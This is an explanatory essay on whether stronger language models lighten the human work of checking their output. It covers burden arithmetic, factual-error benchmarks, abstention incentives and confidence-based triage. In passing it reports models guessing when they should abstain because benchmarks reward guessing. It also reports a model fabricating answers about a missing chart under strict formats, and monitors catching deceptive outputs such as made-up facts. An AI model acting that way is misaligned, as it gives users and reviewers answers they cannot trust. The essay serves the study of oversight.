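# Do Stronger Language Models Reduce the Work of Human Oversight?

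## The claim, and how errors, detection and review time add up

Human oversight of a language model is the work people do to check and correct what the model writes before anyone relies on it. People have to check because a model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. A lawyer who asks a model for a draft brief has to look up the cases it cites, and a programmer has to read the model's code before adding it to a product. Checking is sometimes a legal duty. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) describes human review as a premise that AI governance depends on, and cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and to be able to detect and address anomalies.

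When a language model drafts the summary of a consultation for a patient's record, the doctor compares it with the notes, fixes what is wrong and signs it. In a 2025 study that Naito cites, Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of the sentences in the model's notes were hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements presented as fact, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts counted as omissions. At that hallucination rate, ten summaries of twenty sentences each would contain about three hallucinated sentences. The doctor doesn't know where they are, and so has to read every summary in full. Omissions are also slow to catch, because every sentence in the draft may be true and the doctor can find what is missing only by comparing the draft with the original notes.

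AI developers and some of their customers expect human oversight work to shrink as models improve. Skeptics argue that the remaining errors will be harder to catch. A measure of oversight burden should cover both possibilities, so the term here means the human time spent checking and repairing model output, plus the harm from errors that the checking misses. The definition includes missed errors because otherwise anyone could eliminate the burden by not checking.

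### Four premises of the optimistic argument

The argument that stronger models reduce the work of oversight has four premises: they make fewer errors, they give usable signs of doubt, they supply evidence that a person can check, and their errors resemble the ones people make. These premises are separate, so a model could make errors half as often as its predecessor and still give no sign of where they are.

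The companies that build language models are the most vocal in claiming that stronger models make fewer errors. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model from September 2026, tells users that they can delegate tasks with greater confidence in the model's judgment. It reports a score of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, where lower is better, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large drop, but it may not carry over to a doctor's summaries, because the page discusses hallucination as misleading claims by the model about its own capabilities, and the benchmark may mainly measure those. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said users were handing over coding work that "previously needed close supervision". John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, whom OpenAI quotes, finds that Astra's code needs less iteration before it is ready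 for production. These sellers' descriptions and selected customers' impressions show that the claim has serious backers, but they don't measure the hours anyone spends on review.

Signs of doubt would also save time, by letting a reviewer read the outputs most likely to be wrong and skip or skim the rest, a practice called triage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Needs an 'I Don't Know' Feature* calls checking flagged items, instead of re-reading everything, "the only review pattern that actually saves human time at scale". The signal can be a warning, a question to the user, a confidence figure, or abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Confidence figures can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how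 well the figures rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that gives 80% for every answer, and is right on 80% of them, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its figures cannot help a reviewer choose which answers to check.

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a November 2026 model, states that the model questions and verifies its own work and flags results that don't reproduce. OpenAI describes Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. There is some evidence that users already check work selectively. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent, and found that experienced users let more actions through without checking each one but also interrupted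 more often when something looked unusual. The agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This looks like triage, but counts of pauses and interruptions can't show whether they happened where the errors were.

The premise of checkable evidence is that an answer can come with a source or formal proof that makes it quicker to check than to work out afresh. For two results on gaps between prime numbers, OpenAI published the proofs together with verification materials, so that a mathematician need not trust the model. Outside mathematics, the evidence is usually a citation, and it needs groundedness, which means that the source exists and supports the claim attached to it. Someone or something has to check that. A verifier is anything that judges whether an output is right or wrong, such as a person, a test suite, a proof checker or another model, and a false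 acceptance happens when a verifier passes a wrong output as right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A citation that nobody opens may therefore make review worse. Evidence saves time only if people use it to check the answer, and do so faster than they would have checked the answer alone.

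The remaining factor is the kind of error a model makes. Humanlike errors, the kind people also make on the same task, are appealing because institutions have centuries of practice with them. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) give the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. They accept that such safeguards also apply to AI output to the extent that AI systems err as people do, but they argue that language models err differently. In their account, people's mistakes cluster where their knowledge is thin, and people often know when it is, while a model's mistakes are scattered across subjects and come with the same confidence as its correct answers. The essay dates from January 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since.

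*AI Isn’t Perfect, and That’s OK*, published by the payroll company Justworks, argues that payroll can absorb machine errors because it already has review steps and reconciliation procedures for human ones. The argument rests on how those procedures are designed, not on data. It is most plausible for reconciliation, where two totals fail to match whatever caused the discrepancy, and much less plausible for a colleague's read-through.

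### The case against a falling load

Naito writes about "high-loss" domains such as patent examination, litigation and peer review, and responds to the objection, among others, that supervision will become easier as AI becomes more accurate. Naito defines supervisory load as V × L, where V is the number of outputs that require review and L is the reviewer time each one takes.

Reviewers spend their time on three tasks. They identify what kind of statement a passage is (such as a reported fact, an inference or an opinion), judge it by the standard for that kind, and act on the verdict, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection or writing a software patch. Naito argues that greater accuracy reduces only the time spent judging. A thermometer reading is always a temperature, but a general-purpose model can produce any kind of statement, however accurate it is, so the reviewer still has to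 identify the kind. The work of acting on verdicts even grows, because a better model produces more outputs that people accept and must then act on.

Some of this is open to dispute. When a doctor changes a treatment plan because a summary correctly reported an allergy, that work is medical care and doesn't count as oversight burden under the definition above. Sorting statements might also take less work. Niko Grupen of the legal-AI company Harvey, another customer whom OpenAI quotes, reports that Astra distinguishes documents from established records and points out unsupported assumptions. Naito expects reviewers to keep doing roughly this sorting unaided, but offers no measurements on the point and describes the framework as theoretical and uncalibrated.

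Naito also argues that the error rate will never reach zero in these domains, citing theoretical work on the limits of language models. One result is that a system that answers consistently across equivalent wordings of a problem can't avoid errors unless it can abstain. Even so, the optimists only need an error rate low enough that checking is no longer worth the effort, and how low that is depends on how serious an error would be.

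Naito argues that having a second AI check the work doesn't help. When a person is accountable for the result, someone has to check the second AI too, and that task eventually falls to a human reviewer with limited time. Naito exempts fields where a mechanical or formal check can establish correctness, which is a large exemption for people who produce proofs or programs.

Reviewers may also check less carefully when errors are rare. Naito notes that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. The calculation should therefore use a detection rate measured in the job being assessed.

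### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model produces a batch of outputs and people review some or all of them. Eight quantities describe what happens:

- N is the number of outputs.
- e is the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. (One can also count separate claims within outputs.)
- r is the review share, the fraction of outputs that a person examines.
- c is the number of minutes each examination takes.
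- s is the share of the wrong outputs that fall in the examined part.
- d is the detection rate, the probability that a reviewer who examines a wrong output notices that it is wrong.
- k is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once someone has caught it.
- h is the cost of an escaped error, converted into minutes so that it can go into the same sum.

Review time is N·r·c. The batch contains N·e wrong outputs, of which N·e·s land in front of a reviewer, who catches N·e·s·d of them. The remainder, N·e·(1 − s·d), are escaped errors, meaning errors still present after review. Some of them a reviewer examined and missed, and others nobody examined. Adding the cost of repairs and of escapes gives the whole burden:

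Burden = N·r·c + N·e·s·d·k + N·e·(1 − s·d)·h

This formula is a simplification, because it treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer "corrects" something that was right. But its core is standard. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a paper on paying people who label data with an AI assistant's help, gives the accuracy of the final output as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the chance that the assistant errs and q is the chance that the person catches the error. Naito writes the number of undetected errors as Vp(1 − d). Both are the formula above with s = 1, meaning that everything is reviewed.

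Under full review, then, N·e·(1 − d) errors escape. Write e1 and d1 for the old model and e2 and d2 for the new one. For the same number of outputs, escaped errors fall only if

e2·(1 − d2) < e1·(1 − d1)

The condition is easier to use in terms of the share of errors that reviewers miss, 1 − d. If the error rate falls by some factor, the gain disappears once the missed share rises by the same factor.

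If 10% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers detect 80% of the errors, they catch 80 and miss 20. If a better model cuts the error rate to 4%, there are only 40 errors, but reviewers will still miss 20 if their detection rate falls to 50%. This is because the error rate has fallen by a factor of 2.5 while the share of errors missed has risen by the same factor, from 20% to 50%. With the better model, reviewers would miss 16 errors at 60% detection but 24 at 40%, which is more than they missed with the worse model.

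An organization might not notice the difference, because it sees only the errors its reviewers catch. Those fall from 80 to 24 at 60% detection and from 80 to 16 at 40%, so the reviewers with the lower detection rate would report the bigger improvement. Naito likewise observes that institutions in general respond to the errors they detect. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to estimate d separately, for example by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

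To calculate the total burden in the example, we can use invented figures: 6 minutes to read an output, 15 minutes to repair one, and the equivalent of 5 hours of work for each error that escapes review. The table shows the rounded results for 1,000 outputs.

| Error rate, and what people read | Detection rate | Reading | Errors caught, and repair time | Errors escaped, and their cost | Total burden |
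|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, everything | 80% | 100 h | 80, 20 h | 20, 100 h | 220 h |
| 4%, everything | 80% | 100 h | 32, 8 h | 8, 40 h | 148 h |
| 4%, everything | 60% | 100 h | 24, 6 h | 16, 80 h | 186 h |
| 4%, everything | 40% | 100 h | 16, 4 h | 24, 120 h | 224 h |
| 4%, a random fifth | 80% | 20 h | 6, 2 h | 34, 168 h | 190 h |
| 4%, a fifth that holds 90% of the errors | 80% | 20 h | 29, 7 h | 11, 56 h | 83 h |

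With these weights, the burden breaks even at a detection rate of about 42%. This is slightly below the 50% at which the number of escaped errors breaks even, because reviewers have fewer repairs to make. If escaped errors are weighted more heavily, the two rates move closer together.

### Where reading time can fall

Reading time is the same in the first four rows of the table because its term, N·r·c, doesn't include the error rate, e. Fewer errors by themselves reduce repair time and the harm from errors that escape review, but a doctor who reads every summary still has to read them all. Reading time falls only if people can safely skip some outputs or if each check gets quicker.

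In the example, reviewing a random fifth of the outputs creates a larger burden than reviewing them all. That fifth contains about a fifth of the errors, so s is about equal to r, and the burden is 190 hours, compared with 148 for reading everything at the same detection rate. If a signal of doubt directs the reviewer to a fifth that contains 90% of the errors, the burden falls to 83 hours. Triage therefore reduces the burden only if s is well above r. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much people must read. *READY or Not* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents for businesses, found that two systems 0.3 points apart in accuracy needed human review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same reliability target, according to figures quoted in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *READY or Not* therefore reports oversight burden separately, alongside reliability and operating cost.

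A low enough error rate can also justify skipping without any signal. Reading an output costs c minutes, and with probability e·d it turns an escaped error into a repaired one, which saves h − k. So it pays to read when

c < e·d·(h − k)

With the figures in the table and 80% detection, reading is worthwhile if more than about 2.6% of outputs are wrong. Below that rate, letting the errors through would take less time. If an escaped error took up 100 hours instead of 5, the threshold would drop to about 0.13%, or one output in 800. This is why an error rate that never quite reaches zero troubles a drug regulator much more than someone who drafts routine e-mail. It also helps explain why two people with the same model can both be right when one stops reviewing its outputs and the other keeps reviewing all of them.

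A cruder test compares error rates without using prices. In the example, 2% of the old model's outputs were still wrong after people had reviewed all of them. If a new model's error rate is below 2%, its unreviewed output contains fewer errors than the old model's reviewed output did. Anyone content with the old arrangement could then stop reviewing and be no worse off, provided the new errors are no more harmful than the old ones. That condition may not hold for agents, meaning models that take actions as well as write, because an unwanted action can do more harm than a wrong sentence. Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that agents acting with less human oversight have more room to misread what users want.

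The other route is to make each check quicker. Clear writing and well-placed evidence ought to lower c, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites testers who found that those models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. But c and d aren't independent. In a study of patent examination that Naito cites, Frakes and Wasserman found that when promotions reduced the hours examiners got for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were of lower average validity. Cutting review time helps only if detection doesn't fall, and it probably will fall if a manager simply sets a shorter time.

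### When the number of outputs grows

So far N has stayed the same, but cheaper and better output gives people a reason to produce more of it, and N multiplies every term of the burden. In the example, if the error rate falls from 10% to 4% while the model's users go from 1,000 outputs to 2,500, the number of wrong outputs stays at 100. With full review and 80% detection, 20 errors still escape, and reading takes 250 hours instead of 100. Naito gives a similar case in which AI triples the applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

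There is evidence of such growth where anyone may submit work. Kusumegi and colleagues, whom Naito cites, studied more than two million preprints and found that authors posted more papers once they had adopted language models. The increase ranged from 23.7% to 89.3% and varied with the author's field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

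Naito proves that if load grows at a compound rate and review capacity grows only linearly, load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the head start. One-off savings delay that point by less than one might expect. If load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years.

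Naito's theorem is correct, but it only shows that a one-time improvement can't offset continued growth in volume. Load is volume times average reviewer time per output, so when volume grows 30% a year, load stays flat if time per output falls by about 23% a year, whether through triage or faster checks. Optimists expect a sustained decline like this, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Naito's simulation assumes that time per output stays level or rises, but Naito acknowledges that the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for growing volume.

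It also matters who controls N. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the volume there follows a caseload that the institution controls, so supervision may keep pace. The doctor with the summaries is in a similar position, because the number of patients doesn't rise when the drafts get better. A company that chooses to generate more code takes on more review but also gets the code, so burden per output is the fairer measure of how it is doing. A patent office doesn't choose how many applications arrive or benefit from getting more of them, so the total burden matters more for its examiners. Naito grants that even there the argument would lose its force if mechanical checks could verify a growing share of the outputs.

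## How far factual error rates have fallen

The first premise of the optimistic argument is that stronger models make fewer errors. Developers and testers publish plenty of figures on factual errors, but an "error rate" can be a share of at least four different things:

- Claims: the share of separate factual statements that are wrong.
- Responses: the share of whole answers that contain at least one error, or at least one serious error.
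- Questions asked: the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Declining to answer doesn't count as an error.
- Questions the model could not answer: of the questions it fails to get right, the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

Factual error rates can measure the share of claims that are wrong or the share of responses that contain an error. If one sentence in a twenty-sentence patient summary is false, 5% of the claims are wrong, but the whole response counts as containing an error. Longer answers leave more room for an error, so the two rates can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example from its tests of older models. The reasoning model o3 got slightly fewer of its claims wrong than GPT-4o did (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of its responses contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%).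 o3's average response also contained more correct claims (7.7 against 6.8). The differences in both error rates are small and may be noise.

The term "hallucination rate" is used for different measures. OpenAI has used it for both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of questions answered wrongly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis applies it to the questions a model could not answer.

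### Why models guess

Whether a model guesses or abstains when it doesn't have an answer has a large effect on its error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

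OpenAI traces such guessing to how models learn. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, where nobody has labeled statements true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns. But no pattern predicts a particular person's birthday, so a model that has hardly ever seen that birthday can only produce a plausible date.

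Later training should teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models count only right answers. Guessing "September 10" for someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" never earns one. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses ranks higher, which gives developers a reason to build models that guess.

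A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses w points. A guess that has probability p of being right earns p − w(1 − p) on average, so guessing pays only if

p > w/(1 + w)

With no penalty for wrong answers (w = 0), every guess is worth making. With w = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with w = 9 only when it is more than 90% sure. OpenAI wants developers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests of honesty would have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing.

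This account fits the two small models well, but comparing them isn't a controlled test because they differ in more than how their developers scored them. If OpenAI is right, a developer can cut a model's errors sharply without making it more knowledgeable, and added knowledge won't necessarily reduce errors. OpenAI also suggests that a small model may find it easier to recognize its limits. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence in each answer.

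### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of w = 1. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the developers tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard. The models under test answer from memory, without search, and are instructed to abstain if they aren't confident.

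Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorts the answers into four groups. Asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, a model that answers 24.8 is correct and one that answers 25 is partially correct. An answer of 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Three measures follow from these groups:

Accuracy = correct / all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

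Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 comes first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 is wrong on 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions. Its error rate could also be accurately reported as about 13% of the questions it answers (12/91, leaving partial answers aside) or about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right (12/21).

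Claude 4.1 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, led in November 2025 with an accuracy of 36% and an index of 4.8. By the same calculation, it was wrong on about 31% of the questions, 46% of the answers it gave and 49% of the questions it failed to get right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, gives 48% for the last figure, so the method is accurate to within rounding.

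The next table applies it to two more models from the 2025 test: GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model with an unusually low hallucination rate. The counts are per 1,000 questions.

| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
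| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 360 | 310 | 330 | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 390 | 490 | 120 | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 160 | 220 | 620 | 58% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 13% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.2, but the hallucination rate rose. Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly, which leaves fewer on which it should abstain, but it still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't get right. The benchmark versions aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the improvement was probably larger than it looks.

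Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, yet most of the answers it did give were wrong, so a low rate doesn't show that a model's answers are reliable.

### Which count a reviewer needs

A reviewer's workload depends on how many wrong answers they receive and how many right ones are mixed in. In the burden formula, e is the share of wrong answers among those the model gives. The hallucination rate can't be used for e because it leaves out how often the model knows the answer, but it is more useful for predicting what happens when someone asks about a subject the model knows poorly.

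Unanswered questions also take time, since someone has to find the answer another way, but nobody has to detect them. With Claude 4.1 Opus, a person would have had about 330 unanswered questions or near misses to deal with, and 310 errors to find among 670 answers.

For longer documents, the error rate per response shows how many documents will need correcting, and the error rate per claim, together with the document's length, shows how many corrections to expect in each. The doctor checking summaries needs both rates, preferably with serious errors counted separately.

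Google's Gemini 4 Argon strikes a different balance between accuracy and errors than Fable 5.2. Its hallucination rate is about 4%, so it gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. Its accuracy is at most about 66%. With so few errors, a higher accuracy would give it a net score above 64, but Fable 5.2 holds the top three scores, from 67 down to 64, at three effort settings.

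Per 1,000 questions, Argon gives 14 to 40 wrong answers, compared with 120 for Fable 5.2, but it leaves at least about 320 questions without a full answer, compared with about 90. Argon is the better choice where an undetected error does serious harm and looking things up is easy. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, which is consistent with OpenAI's remark about small models and their limits.

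A model's general ability does not reliably predict how it does on these measures. Jackson and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which ranks below the leading models on many other tests, scored higher on the index than several more capable models. Only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

The leading models have improved a great deal since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. These figures imply that the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by at least 45%, whatever Sol's accuracy was.

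AA-Omniscience is a hard test of memory, and models' error rates on it are much higher than a reviewer should expect in ordinary work with search turned on. It is better for comparing models than for estimating how many errors a batch of documents will contain.

### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's tests for the GPT-5 release in August 2025 come closer to ordinary work. They used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, checked the responses for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI found that 4.5% of claims made by gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, were wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3. The share of responses with at least one major error was 4.8%, compared with 22.0% for o3. The faster gpt-5-main also improved on its predecessor, GPT-4o. Its share of wrong claims was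 9.6%, down from 12.9%, and 11.6% of its responses had at least one major error, down from 20.6%.

The per-claim and per-response error rates for gpt-5-thinking are close, even though a response contains several claims, because only the per-claim rate includes minor errors. The number of correct claims per response (7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3) implies roughly 0.3 wrong claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3. If gpt-5-thinking's errors were independent of one another, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one error, major or minor. A reviewer who has to correct every error would therefore have far more to do than the 4.8% per-response rate suggests.

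OpenAI checked the grader by having people assess claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This supports relying on the grader but raises some doubt about human review. The disagreements also make the exact percentages less trustworthy than the comparison between the two models, because the same grader judged both.

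The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. On open-ended factual prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. On SimpleQA without web access, it gave wrong answers 40% of the time, compared with 46% for o3, a relative reduction of only 13%.

OpenAI has continued to compare new models with their predecessors, but not always on the same kind of prompt. The later rows of the next table draw on OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), *Introducing GPT-5.4*, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

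| Newer model and predecessor | Prompts | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking and o3 | Representative of ChatGPT traffic | Wrong claims 4.5%, down from 12.7%; responses with a major error 4.8%, down from 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT queries | Responses with errors 6.1%, down from 8.8%, with search; 12.0%, down from 12.7%, without |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | Prompts where users had flagged errors | Claims 33% less likely to be false; responses 18% less likely to contain any error |
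| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Conversations where users had flagged errors | "Slightly fewer" factual errors |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Conversations where users had flagged errors | "Substantially fewer" factual errors |

In OpenAI's test at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 reduced the share of responses with errors by about 31% with search and by under 6% without it. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from finding and using sources better, and a company that runs the model without web access would get little of it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives a more cautious assessment of production prompts, on which GPT-5.2 performed "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. With browsing, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five domains, including law, tax and current events.

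Error rates from different releases aren't directly comparable. The news site AIgazine reports that the December 2025 card gave GPT-5's thinking model an error rate of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. In August the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. AIgazine is a secondary source, though its 8.8% for GPT-5.1's responses matches OpenAI's launch page. If its other values are right too, the error rate for nearly the same model fell by about three quarters when measured by claim but rose by about half when measured by response, which suggests that the test changed.

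The switch to flagged conversations matters more. OpenAI chose conversations prone to hallucination, and warns that error rates on them are much higher than in production. They also favor newer models, because an earlier model made mistakes in them, and a different model of equal quality would probably avoid some of those mistakes.

A more serious limitation for the study of oversight is that people flag only the errors they notice. If a model made far fewer of the errors that users catch but just as many of the ones they miss, this test would still show a large improvement. OpenAI's published factuality comparisons have relied on user-flagged prompts since GPT-5.4, so there is no representative figure for GPT-6 Astra to compare with the 4.5% and 4.8% from 2025.

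OpenAI's launch figure for Astra doesn't fill the gap, because it mainly concerns the model's claims about itself. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the rate on the launch page also changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, while GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Astra's rate was well below Sol's in both versions, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how precisely the benchmark measures the difference.

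### Newer models that did worse

Error rates have also risen in places. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% and its share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. AIgazine's figures also show GPT-5.1 doing slightly worse than GPT-5 on ChatGPT prompts, with 1.5% of claims wrong instead of 1.1%. A user would be unlikely to notice changes this small.

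A much larger reversal occurred on a test in which OpenAI asks about a chart but removes the image. The model should say that the chart is missing. In the GPT-5 card, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. Four months later, in December, OpenAI reported 34% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 reached 89% when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a bare integer, and 54% when it didn't. The December test may differ in its details from the first, but within it the rate more than doubled from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 on the strict prompts.

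OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of abstaining. This matters for oversight because strict formats are common in automated work, where a program collects a number from each document, nobody reads the model's prose, and an invented number looks like any other. For the same release, OpenAI's monitors detected a fall in deceptive behavior in production traffic from 7.7% to 1.6%, a category that includes making up facts or citations. GPT-5.2 was therefore better on average but much worse in one situation, and a reviewer who relied on the average would have checked too little in that situation.

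The evidence of a setback in GPT-5.6 is weaker. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol generate a new final reply for past ChatGPT conversations and used another model to label the results. OpenAI implies that fabricated facts were more common than with GPT-5.5, but it doesn't list this change as statistically significant. It also describes the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low and the judge for that category as less precise than others. The result doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 was less factual, but together with the "slightly fewer" errors on flagged conversations, it suggests that this release brought little progress.

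### How much worse reviewers could get before the gain disappears

The first premise, that stronger models make fewer factual errors, holds well across larger steps, such as from o3 to GPT-5 or from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.2. It is much less reliable from one release to the next, or for a particular kind of task. The more the error rate falls, the larger the share of errors reviewers can miss before the number of missed errors returns to its earlier level.

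Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the share of ChatGPT responses with a major error fell by a factor of 4.6. By this measure, unreviewed responses from gpt-5-thinking contained about as many major errors as o3's would have after a reviewer had caught 78% of them. If reviewers had been missing 20% of o3's major errors, they would have to miss 92% of gpt-5-thinking's for the same number to get through.

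From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, a much smaller drop in detection would cancel the gain. With search, the share of responses with errors fell by a factor of 1.44, so detection would only have to drop from 80% to 71%. Without search, the share fell by a factor of 1.06, and a drop from 80% to 79% would be enough.

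## Whether a model's stated confidence tells a reviewer where to look

A doctor can safely skip some summaries only if something marks the ones most likely to be wrong. The optimistic argument's second premise is that the model can mark them itself, by giving low confidence to the answers it gets wrong.

A user can get a confidence signal in several ways. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probabilities of the tokens in its answer are one measure of confidence. Companies often hide these numbers, but anyone can ask a model to state a percentage along with its answer. Hedging words such as "probably" are a rougher version of that percentage. A user can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points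 out that each repeat takes more computation. If the model either answers or abstains, the user sees only whether its confidence passed a cutoff that the model sets.

All of these signals come from the model rather than from checking its answer against the facts. A model that has learned a wrong date from many web pages may give that date ten times out of ten, with a high probability and no hedge.

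### Calibration and discrimination in numbers

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from actual accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

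Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. Model A gives 90% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, which is perfect, but its AUROC is only 0.5. A reviewer with time for 200 answers has to choose them at random, and they will contain about 20 of the 100 errors. Model B gives 99% confidence on 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 54% on the other 200, of which 108 are right. Its ECE is also 0, but its AUROC is 0.90, and the 200 low-confidence answers contain 92 of the 100 errors.

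Bad calibration harms triage much less. If model B's figures were all 30 points too low, its ECE would be 0.30, but the ranking would not change and the reviewer would still open the same 200 answers. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, recommends choosing a signal for its discrimination when setting a threshold, and for its calibration when showing the figure to clinicians.

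### Triage step by step

The idea of letting a classifier pass on its doubtful cases goes back at least to work by Chow in 1970, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). With a language model, it takes four steps:

1. Collect a pilot sample of outputs, have people label each one right or wrong, and rank them by confidence.
2. Work out the error rate above each possible threshold, and choose the lowest threshold at which that rate is tolerable.
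3. On new work, review the outputs below the threshold and accept the rest unread.
4. Keep checking a random sample of the accepted outputs, since the pilot may not resemble later work.

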